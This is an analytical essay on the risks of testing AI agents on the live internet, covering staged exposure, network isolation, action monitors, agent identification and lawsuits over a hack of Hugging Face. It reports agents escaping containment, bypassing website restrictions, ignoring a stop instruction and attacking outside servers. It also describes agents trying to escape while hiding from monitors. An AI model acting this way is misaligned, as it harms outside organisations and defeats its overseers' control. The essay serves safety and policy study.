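The precautionary principle is meant to guide decisions when scientists can't yet prove or rule out a danger. It has a weak and a strong form. A well-known weak version, in the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. The UN's World Charter for Nature of 1982 is stricter, and says that activities should not proceed when their potential harmful effects are not fully understood. According to the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, the strong version differs from the weak one because it reverses the burden of proof and isn't limited to serious or irreversible threats.

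In the new agent's case, the weak version supports paying for a good replica even though nobody has proved that the agent is dangerous. The strong version would forbid open access until the developer had shown that the agent was safe. No finite number of clean runs can prove that, so the strong version might forbid open access forever.

Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance, because every choice creates some risk, including doing nothing. A developer that doesn't test on the live internet may release an agent with a fault that only a real website would have revealed. The principle would seem to forbid both running the test and skipping it.

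This objection is strong when the danger will arrive whatever the decision-maker does. AISI doesn't control when companies release their models, so if it stops testing, the public may face the same models with less warning. The objection is much weaker for a developer, who also decides when to release the agent and can postpone both the live test and the launch while improving the replica. Postponing them has drawbacks, but if the principle covers only serious or irreversible harm, it covers an attack on a hospital and not a late product.

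The precautionary principle also faces formal objections. The philosopher Martin Peterson proved that certain precise versions of it contradict other criteria for good decisions. Some defenders replied that his proofs don't cover the cases the principle is meant for, where people can't assign probabilities or compare the values at stake. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) extends the results to those cases. This is a problem for anyone who wants the principle to rank every option. It is less of a problem for modest uses, such as demanding better evidence before an agent gets access to services where it could do irreversible harm.

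### "A rival will do it anyway"

A developer may accept all this and still argue that caution is pointless because a competitor will soon run the same test. If outsiders will face the risk anyway, skipping the test would deprive the developer of useful information without protecting anyone.

A developer can reduce the total risk by testing more safely, even if a competitor tests on the live internet anyway. One company's test usually adds to the risk from the other's instead of replacing it. Suppose the competitor's live test has a 1% chance of a bad outcome. If the developer runs an equally risky test, the chance of at least one bad outcome is about 2%. If it first uses a replica that catches 80% of bad cases, the chance is about 1.2%.

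The developer might answer that it would lose customers during the delay. But if those customers buy a similar agent from the competitor, the sales have only moved from one company to another. The developer's loss is real, but it isn't a loss to society, so it doesn't justify putting the table-tennis club at risk.

A better version of the argument is that if careful developers fall behind, careless ones will have the most capable agents and set the standards for everyone else. This could justify some risk, but only if the careful developer stays careful while it competes. Every competitor can make the same argument and point to the others as proof that it had no choice. Genus and Stirling report Collingridge's concern that competition makes technology harder to correct, because it narrows the range of options and dulls people's critical judgement. A developer under pressure from a rival therefore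 has more reason than usual to get an outside opinion on whether its test is necessary.

The influence argument is also a weak reason to skip any particular precaution. A company that uses it to avoid spending a week on a replica would need to show that the delay would make it lose its place in the industry.

### The cost of delay

Delay can also harm people outside the company. A security agent might find a flaw in hospital software before criminals do, and a research agent might speed up work on a treatment. Sunstein is right that inaction has victims too, and they are easy to ignore because nobody can identify them.

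In the numerical example, if the time spent on the replica causes society an extra loss of 6, the threshold for using it rises from about 0.25% to about 1%. A real emergency could therefore justify a live test that would otherwise be wrong. For example, if criminals were already using a model to attack hospitals, it might be right to test a defence on real systems, preferably those of hospitals that had agreed, before anyone had built a good replica.

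But the developer has to say what delaying the particular test would hold up, for how long, and why a safer test wouldn't provide the same information in time. It isn't enough that AI may one day save lives, and holding up a week of hall bookings doesn't meet the standard either. AISI works on urgent problems, but it hasn't suggested that anyone would have come to harm if it had taken the time to set up finer controls on internet access before its July test.

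Accidents cause delays as well. After a patient died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999, the American regulator tightened its controls, and critics say its caution set the field back by years. Even if they are right that it overreacted, researchers in a new field should expect a strong reaction to a death. The incidents of 2026 likewise led Anthropic and Trajectory Labs to halt tests. Asking Epoch AI for permission first would probably have delayed Trajectory Labs by only a few days.

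## Limiting a live test before, during and after it

The developer of the choir's agent could replace its week of open access with a much smaller test. In staged exposure, a developer widens an agent's access in steps, each taken only if the previous one went well. The plan below is invented, but it uses precautions that testers adopted or recommended after the incidents of 2026.

| Stage | What the agent can reach | Condition for moving on |
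|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replicas of several booking sites | 3,000 errands without serious harm |
| 2 | Live pages of 20 community centres, to read only | 300 errands with no attempt to go beyond those pages |
| 3 | Test bookings at five centres that have agreed | 100 errands whose results the centres' staff have confirmed |
| 4 | Real errands for 50 choirs, with the user's approval before each booking | A review of every complaint and every blocked action |

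By the rule of three, 3,000 errands without serious harm in stage 1 put the upper limit on the rate of serious harm at about 0.1% per errand. At that rate, the 100 test bookings in stage 3 would have about a 10% chance of causing serious harm at least once. The agent may also behave worse on real websites than on replicas, so the developer should keep stage 3 small and tell the five centres about the risk.

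OpenAI took a similar approach with a model it used internally for long-running tasks. After the model took unwanted actions, OpenAI paused its internal deployment, turned the failures into new tests, rebuilt the safeguards, and then gave the model back to a limited group of staff. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. This is the company's own account of a short period, but it is an example of a developer going back a stage when something went wrong.

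OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out a general sequence of contained research, internal deployment under close monitoring, and then release. Internal deployment can still affect people outside the company if staff use the agent on the live internet. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Claude worked around websites' restrictions during Anthropic's internal use as well as its tests.

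### Before the test

Before stage 2, the developer should write down what it can learn only from real websites, such as whether the centres' defences block the agent and whether a confirmation code arrives before the page times out. It should use the replica to test whether the agent will take another group's slot. AISI switched on internet access as a matter of routine in its July test, but now requires its testers to justify it each time.

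Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and most evaluation. Irregular and AISI argue that some hacking tests do need internet access to be realistic. Their argument is plausible for a simulated hacking campaign, but it doesn't justify open internet access for an agent that books halls.

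The developer then lists the sites the agent may visit and what it may do on each. In stage 3 the agent may use the five centres' booking pages and read one mailbox, but it may not open accounts, post publicly or write to anyone else. AISI's agents needed the internet only to download tools, so a short list of download sites would have been enough. A list makes the test less realistic. If the booking page is missing, the agent can't go looking for the volunteer's home address, so the developer won't find out whether it would have. The developer can study that in stage 1 with a simulated inbox.

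Getting the centres' agreement avoids repeating Trajectory Labs' mistake of testing on Epoch AI's website without asking. The request should name the model, the dates, the maximum number of bookings and a person who can stop the test at any time. The centres could reserve an unused room for the test bookings, so that no table-tennis club loses its slot. Arranging this may take a week or two and perhaps require a fee, and the sample will favour cooperative centres.

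The developer also has to tell the agent what its limits are. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people, and Anthropic had wrongly told its agents that they had no internet access. The choir's agent should be told that the centres are real, which actions it may take, and that "the hall is full" is an acceptable result. AISI now also checks that an agent can solve each task in the intended way.

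Such instructions take almost no effort to add, but agents don't always follow them. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes a run in which Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form although Anthropic had told it to stop before that point. Detailed instructions also make the test less like real use, because few secretaries would think to tell an agent not to deceive anyone. The developer could leave out these instructions in half the replica errands and compare the results.

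Finally, the developer checks that no invented name is already in use. Irregular, whose fictional company shared its name with a real one, now recommends repeating the check before every run, because people register new domains all the time. Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to finish a set of evaluations, so software would have to do most of the checking.

The internet's naming rules reserve some endings, such as ".test", so that no public website can use them, but a model might take such an address as a sign of a test. Buying an ordinary domain for a few pounds a year avoids that sign and ensures that the address doesn't belong to a stranger. The developer should also use a domain it owns for the invented choir's email addresses, or the centres may send their confirmations to someone else.

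### While the agent is running

Software outside the agent has to enforce the list of permitted sites. Irregular's instructions gave its agents the correct addresses inside the simulation, but in a handful of runs they still targeted the real company. The safest arrangement blocks every connection to a site not on the list, and in stage 2 it also blocks any request that could change something. Before the run, the developer can try to open a forbidden page from the test machine. This check would have revealed the open connection in Anthropic's tests.

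Each service on the list is also a possible way out, as OpenAI found with the service its agents used to install software. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company has redesigned its networks so that a failure in one component doesn't by itself give an agent internet access.

To test the new design, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to escape. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found previously unknown flaws, but no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the test also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, whose developers have since released a corrected version.

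Outside confirmation of OpenAI's repairs is limited. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One of them could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI says its new isolation requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Physically disconnecting data centres from the internet would be stricter still. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said this would require research teams to work at data centres around the world, and he questioned whether the extra security would be worth it. The choir's developer, by contrast, has only one test machine and a handful of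 permitted addresses, so setting up network restrictions should take a few days at most.

A person or a program also has to monitor the agent as it works. Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of this problem in *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, comparing it to the one facing biologists in 1975, who agreed on containment rules for recombinant DNA experiments before anyone knew how dangerous the new molecules were. They built a monitor, itself a language model, that scores the safety of each action involving the internet or the computer's files before the agent carries it out. A low score stops the test.

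Naihin and colleagues tested the monitor on records from AutoGPT, an early agent, after replacing 30% of the agent's outputs with unsafe or irrelevant ones. The monitor caught 98.3% of the bad outputs, and 82.1% of its alarms were correct, which implies that it also flagged about 9% of the harmless outputs. Bad actions are much rarer in a real test. If one action in 1,000 were bad, the monitor would raise roughly 90 false alarms for every correct one, and a harmless ten-step booking would have about a 60% chance of being stopped.

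The 98.3% is probably too high as well. The researchers wrote only 57 different bad outputs, so many of them probably appeared in both the data used to adjust the monitor and the data used to test it. The monitor ran on GPT-3.5, and a newer model would probably do better, but false alarms will still outnumber correct ones whenever bad outputs are rare enough.

OpenAI's new monitoring system runs detectors that need little compute on everything the model generates, then uses more compute-intensive automated investigators to examine only what the detectors flag. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools that involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its earlier monitoring concentrated on training runs and internal deployment. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

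AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Monitoring is easier for the choir's developer than for someone running a hacking test, because an agent that looks for passwords while booking a hall stands out. If each errand takes five minutes, one person could watch all 100 in stage 3 in a little over eight hours.

A monitor is useful only if somebody acts on its warnings. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff correctly traced an alert to a test but let the run continue. Under the company's new rule, staff no longer need proof of danger to stop a run. They should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm about a critical security boundary is false.

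The system also aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so an agent might keep running for an hour. Mythos 5's malicious package was public for about that long, and 15 systems ran it. Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that relying on detection after an incident won't be enough.

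The choir's developer can use a stricter rule, because interrupting a test booking does very little harm. It could stop the run automatically at the first request to an unlisted site and investigate afterwards. The run should also stop if a centre complains or the agent reaches a fixed maximum number of actions. Needless stops waste time, though, and OpenAI later relaxed its deliberately cautious first controls on the long-running model because they interrupted work too often. A developer that relaxes a control should treat the change as a new stage and go back to a small number of errands.

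### After the run

After saving a copy as evidence, the developer cancels the test bookings and removes anything else the agent left behind. AISI worked with GitHub to delete what its agents had left there. Some of its later agents had reused an earlier agent's accounts, so a tester should clean up after each run instead of waiting until the end. Cleanup is easier if the software records every booking, account and message as the agent creates it.

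The developer should then tell the centres what happened, including any problems they didn't notice. With five centres, it can do this the same day. After its much larger review, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. AISI contacted affected parties, including GitHub users who had interacted with its agents.

Records help with all of this. Anthropic found its July incidents by searching old transcripts and encouraged other developers to do the same. The choir's developer should save the network traffic as well as the model's written reasoning, because the reasoning can misrepresent what the model is doing. Sharing these records would help other developers but could expose hirers' names or login details. Irregular suggests that organisations agree in advance on how to share transcripts. The developer could publish a description of each fault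 and withhold the private details.

### Pauses and restarts

After the July incidents, AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. It also said it planned an independent review by METR. Irregular disabled the evaluation with the matching company name, set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and began planning a clearer way to agree on each test's set-up with its customers. Clearer agreements would help prevent misunderstandings like the one with Anthropic.

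Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended all cyber evaluations that might reach the internet. External testing resumed about a month later, according to The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026). Kobie's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also changed its training because it no longer blamed the incidents on security faults alone.

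| Announced | What stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30 July | Cyber evaluations that might reach the internet | External tests of unreleased models had resumed by 1 September, under new rules |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Some work resumed under stricter isolation, while other work stayed on hold |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | Resumed on 1 October without live internet access |
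| Anthropic, 9 October | Live internet access in internal evaluations | Anthropic will keep the limits until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable |

Anthropic's October decision followed its wider search for incidents outside hacking tests. In one incident, Claude Mythos Preview encountered an error in a university's online analysis tool and then ran its own commands on the university's server. Anthropic has moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. It is also removing or fixing training exercises that reward a model for getting around restrictions. In the company's tests, its new blocking tools stopped every reported case, but that is weak evidence that they would stop unreported ones.

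OpenAI's September pause was its second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company says it paused because a model found a way out of its offline environment on 20 September. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training, which is a good reason to contain them more strictly than finished products.

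OpenAI's models now train on a large collection of stored web pages. The company says live access will stay off until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that it did not describe those safeguards. Stored pages protect website owners during training, but OpenAI's products still have to work on real websites, so the company has reason to add a small live stage with websites that have agreed to take part.

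### How a website could recognise an agent

The five centres know who is testing on their websites, but most site owners have to find out for themselves. The oldest tool site owners have for limiting automated visits is the robots.txt file. The community centre could use it to ask all automated visitors, or only those with certain names, to stay away from its booking pages.

A robots.txt file is only a request. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many internet standards, says in its 2022 standard for robots.txt that the rules are not a form of access authorisation. Visitors also choose the names they give. A site can use the file to ask software not to open a page, but there is no standard way to allow software to read a calendar while forbidding it to make bookings. Some developers may argue that a file written for crawlers doesn't apply to an agent on a user's errand. And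 a maintainer whose project is on GitHub can't use the file to refuse agents, because GitHub controls it for the whole site.

A signed web request is better evidence of who is visiting. The developer creates a pair of matching digital keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other. Its software signs each request with the secret key, and the centre's server checks the signature with the published one. Another company can't produce a valid signature without the secret key. The centre can use the signature to identify whose software sent the request and whom to contact, but not to identify the user or predict whether the agent will behave well. A missing signature means little, since people's browsers don't normally sign their requests either.

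Chan and colleagues propose identifiers for individual agents that could also be linked to a responsible person or company. They compare this link to a car's number plate, which need not reveal the driver's name to passers-by. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only under agreed conditions. The identifier could also carry certificates, for example about which tools the agent can use, but their reliability would depend on the checks behind them. They cite a scheme that certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks, and a study that found sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one.

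They also suggest separate channels for agents. The centre's server, which can answer 20 requests a second, could reserve 15 of them for people and leave five for agents. If agents overloaded their channel, human visitors could still book. This works only if agents use the channel, so the centre would have to make it more convenient for them than the ordinary pages.

Some agents will carry no identifier. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes tracing them through the companies that host their models. Suppose an unknown agent keeps requesting the centre's calendar. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, arranges for an unusual reference number to appear on the page. It then asks the model company to look for that number in its logs from within a few minutes of the visit. A match identifies the account, and the company can warn the user or stop the agent.

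In the researchers' tests, the method worked almost every time when the operator was not trying to avoid detection. It depends on an honest company that keeps logs, so it can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own machines. The centre would also need an authorised body willing to take up a small complaint.

Tracing and identification both reduce users' privacy. Tracing requires a model company to keep records of what its customers' agents read, which may include medical or legal pages. A permanent identifier for the secretary's agent would let websites combine their records of its visits. An identifier shared by all the developer's customers would reveal less about her, but the centre could then block a misbehaving agent only by blocking every customer's agent. Chan and colleagues also warn that less anonymity could endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers.

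Small developers would have to manage keys, keep logs, answer tracing requests and perhaps pay for certificates. They may also lose access if large websites accept signatures only from familiar companies. A volunteer who builds an agent for blind users could sign every request correctly and still be blocked. Websites could instead give an unfamiliar developer's agents a low request limit at first and raise it if the agents cause no trouble.

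## Legal responsibility for what an agent does to outsiders

Even if the community centre traces a damaging visit to a particular company's agent, it needs legal grounds to make that company pay. Several agents broke into other people's computers in 2026, but hacking law fits badly when no person told the software to break in, because lawmakers had human intruders in mind.

### Access and intent

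The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), a victim who sues under the act must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, without permission or beyond the permission it had, and obtained information by doing so. The victim must also prove a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. A small website could fail on the loss requirement alone, because 40 hours of staff time at $30 an hour comes to only $1,200.

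The agent can't be the defendant, because it is neither a person nor a company, and it has no money to pay damages. The centre would have to show that the developer, the tester or the user intentionally accessed its server. At a hearing about shopping agents in June 2026, Judge John Hinderaker said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI. He also asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a news report republished by Stockopedia.

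British law has a similar problem. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that a person commits an offence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 only if they intend to get unauthorised access. The law firm thinks it may therefore not be an offence to carelessly or recklessly release a system that then does the damage by itself. This could matter to AISI, a British body that deliberately gave its agents internet access but did not intend them to attack anyone.

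### The Morris worm

An American court dealt with a runaway experiment long before there were AI agents. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security without disrupting anyone's work, so he had the worm check whether each computer already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would block the worm by making their computers falsely report a copy, so he had it copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check. Thousands of computers slowed down or crashed, and the network was so clogged that a message explaining how to stop the worm arrived too late to help.

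A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He appealed, arguing that he had not intended any damage, but the appeals court held in *United States v. Morris* (1991) that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. His sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050 stood.

The security expert Bruce Schneier has asked how the Hugging Face case differs from Morris's. The main difference is what the experimenters intended. Morris wrote a program to enter other people's computers and misjudged the consequences. OpenAI had tried to keep its agents off the internet, so it can argue that it never intended the access. Anthropic falls somewhere in between, because it told its agents to break into computers but thought all those computers were part of the exercise.

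OpenAI's argument is weaker if its staff knew what was happening. A person who knows that her software breaks into other people's computers, and keeps running it, can hardly call the next break-in unintended. By July, OpenAI's staff had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission and had traced their message board to a test. But staff could have known that agents can get online without knowing that they would attack a company, and a court would have to decide how much knowledge is enough.

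### The suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology

On 29 September 2026 a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a California court over the Hugging Face attack. California's computer crime statute, section 502 of its Penal Code, covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else's computer to be accessed. The word "causes" makes the statute easier to apply to agents, since a developer can cause access without accessing the computer directly.

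*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI's employees or officers of causing the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST bases this partly on OpenAI's decisions to disable the agents' cyber safeguards and to give them tasks they could not solve as intended. It also alleges that the agents acted "knowingly", which is harder to argue if they are not legal persons.

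Somebody is wilfully blind, roughly, if they suspect the truth and deliberately avoid confirming it. LASST can point out that OpenAI restarted its tests days after agents had crashed an internal service. But OpenAI says the leaders who made that decision did not know about the message board. If so, they may have been careless without being wilfully blind. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's argument that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law". Even if the harm to Hugging Face is clear, proving what OpenAI's employees knew is difficult.

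Another Californian law, signed in 2025, stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Civil Code section 1714.46). OpenAI therefore can't escape liability just by saying that its agents chose to attack Hugging Face. It can still argue that it could not have foreseen the attack, or that somebody else was partly at fault. LASST also still has to prove knowledge under the computer crime statute.

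LASST wasn't the victim, so it also has to show that it has a right to sue. Its claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private party sue only if it has lost money or property. LASST argues that it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST is asking for an order stopping OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access and from using unfair business practices. Such an order would change how OpenAI tests its models but not pay for Hugging Face's repairs.

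### California v. OpenAI

California brought a broader case on 16 November 2026. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance.

A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California wants the court to weigh the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users against the social value of unsafe testing. This largely avoids the question of who "accessed" Hugging Face, but American courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a public nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint,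 while in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned one against an opioid manufacturer.

The unfair competition claim is partly about OpenAI's public statements. The state alleges that the company told the public that its tests ran under strict control and constant oversight, when it was missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. That part of the claim could succeed even if nobody at OpenAI knew that an attack was under way.

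The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and not all of them are confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have affected only OpenAI's own systems.

California is seeking court orders to stop the alleged misconduct, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of any resulting profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 violations by each, the penalties would total $400,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much higher if the court counted each misleading statement separately, but an order that changed how OpenAI tests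 would probably still matter more.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* also quotes him as saying that the company has worked constructively with the Attorney General's office, which accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. In Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), he calls OpenAI's effort to understand and address its models' behaviour "extensive and transparent".

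Pusateri is right that other companies' agents have attacked outsiders, and it would be unfair to treat OpenAI as the only offender. But a practice can be careless even if the whole industry follows it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although few tugs carried them at the time. OpenAI's own description of the attack could also help the state, which complains that the company lacked proper safeguards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" that revealed what capable agents can do "without proper safeguards".

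No court had ruled on these allegations when the state filed its case, and there has been no sign since of a ruling or a significant new filing in either California suit.

### When the user agrees and the website refuses

Once an agent is on sale, it acts on websites at the instruction of a user rather than the developer. The secretary may have told her agent to use the centre's booking page even though the centre's terms forbid agents. The leading case on this is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, about the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop on Amazon for its users.

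According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the release of Perplexity's Comet assistant that the company's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred the assistant from customers' Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, under this decision, an agent's access could be illegal even with the user's permission.

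The federal appeals court for the western United States, the Ninth Circuit, lifted the ban on 4 August. Its reasoning depended on how the assistant works:

1. The user tells the assistant what to buy.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for the next step.
4. The browser, on the user's own machine, sends the request to Amazon.

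The Ninth Circuit found that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. It described the assistant as "a tool, not a person". Amazon's claim under California's computer crime statute failed for the same reason. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's warning that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The court did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, such as for damage the assistant caused.

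The court did not decide whether the user's permission is enough, because it found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon at all. It had held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that users' permission did not protect a company that kept using Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. A developer whose own servers contact the website, as they do when an agent's browser runs in the cloud, may therefore still need the website's permission.

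Websites can also forbid agents in their terms of service. The business network LinkedIn largely lost an appeal under the hacking law against hiQ, a company that collected LinkedIn users' public profiles, but LinkedIn later won on breach of contract and settled for a $500,000 judgment. If the secretary accepted the centre's terms and then sent an agent, the centre could have a contract claim against her, even though she probably never read the terms. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman writes that ordinary people could face legal trouble if every website set its own rules for access, but that a website that clearly refuses agents has a reasonable claim to the law's support.

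In September, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then amended its complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon argued Perplexity's servers behaved differently from how the company had described them to the appeals court. If Amazon proves this, the August ruling may not help Perplexity much, since it rested on how those servers behaved.

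*Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable. By 1 December, the judge had dismissed parts of Amazon's amended suit but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

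None of this gives testers much protection. A developer that tests its own agent on a live website is also the agent's user. If the agent is only a tool, the obvious party to hold responsible is whoever started the test. OpenAI could still say that it did not know what its agents would do, but it could not pass the responsibility to a customer.

### Three rules for one damaged website

Hacking law is mainly about wrongful entry, but most harm from agents may have more to do with carelessness. Suppose the choir's agent visits 100 small websites in a live test without their owners' knowledge. On the community centre's site, the agent runs into an error, tries to repair it and deletes the year's bookings. The centre has to spend $10,000 to recover the records and refund its customers.

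Suppose each website had a 1% chance of damage on this scale, so the expected damage from the whole test was also $10,000. For $2,000, the developer could have installed software that blocks nine out of ten damaging actions, reducing the expected damage to $1,000. For another $3,000, it could have hired someone to watch every run and stop the rest.

Under **negligence**, the developer would have to pay if it failed to take reasonable care. One common test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in an American case in 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. The blocking software costs $2,000 and prevents $9,000 of expected damage, so a developer that left it out was negligent and owes the centre $10,000. Hiring an observer costs $3,000 and prevents at most another $1,000, so a developer that used only the software took reasonable care, and the centre would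 bear its own loss. Without the developer's records, the centre might be unable to prove that a precaution was missing, and courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial losses.

**Strict liability** would make the developer pay however careful it had been. Courts apply this rule to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. In the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner had to pay when water from his new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, although he had not been careless himself. A hacking test that escapes its containment is fairly similar, but a court would probably not consider a hall-booking agent unusually dangerous.

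**Nuisance** fits the centre's case worst. Private nuisance protects people's use of their land, so it wouldn't cover a website. A public nuisance has to affect many people, so deleting a single calendar wouldn't qualify. If the agent had damaged most of the 100 websites, the state might be able to sue, and the court could order the developer to stop. Nuisance is therefore more useful for stopping a pattern of small harms than for compensating any one victim.

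| Rule | Developer without the blocking software | Developer with the software but no observer | Main difficulty for the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Pays $10,000 | Pays nothing | Proving what care was missing |
| Strict liability | Pays $10,000 | Pays $10,000 | Persuading a court that the rule applies |
| Public nuisance | May have to change or stop its tests | May have to change or stop its tests | Needing harm to many people |

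### Safe tests and useful tests

Under both negligence and strict liability, the developer has good reason to install the blocking software and no reason to hire the observer. The two rules differ in whether they give the developer reason to run the test at all, a point the economist Steven Shavell made about accidents in general in 1980.

With the software installed, the test costs the developer $2,000 and leaves outsiders with $1,000 of expected damage. If the results are worth $2,500 to the developer and nothing to anyone else, the test does more harm than good. Under negligence, the developer would run it because it doesn't have to pay for the remaining damage. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $3,000 in all and would cancel the test.

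But strict liability can also deter a useful test. If the developer publishes its findings and other people gain $5,000 from them, the test is worth $7,500 in total and costs $3,000, for a net gain of $4,500. The developer's own share is still only $2,500, so it would cancel the test under strict liability. Under negligence, the test would go ahead, and the website owner who happened to be harmed would bear the loss. A grant of a little over $500 would also make the test worthwhile for the developer under strict liability, and the centre would still get its money back.

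For live tests on websites whose owners haven't agreed, strict liability therefore seems the better rule, with public money for tests whose results benefit everyone. The tester chooses the agent, the task and the websites, and it can buy insurance. A volunteer-run site like the centre's can't prepare for every outside experiment, so its lack of a backup or better protection seems a weak defence for the tester. If owners have agreed to a test, they and the tester can settle in advance who pays for what, and negligence would be a reasonable rule for anything the agreement leaves out.

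Both rules depend on victims finding out who harmed them. If only one harm in ten led to a claim, a developer without the blocking software would expect to pay $1,000 in damages, half the price of the software. It would then be cheaper to leave the websites unprotected, whichever rule applied. Notifying victims and keeping records therefore affect how safely developers test. Liability is also weak against very large harms. A start-up with $1 million can't pay for $100 million of damage, so it may take no more care than if the possible damage were $1 million.

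### Why a victim might not sue

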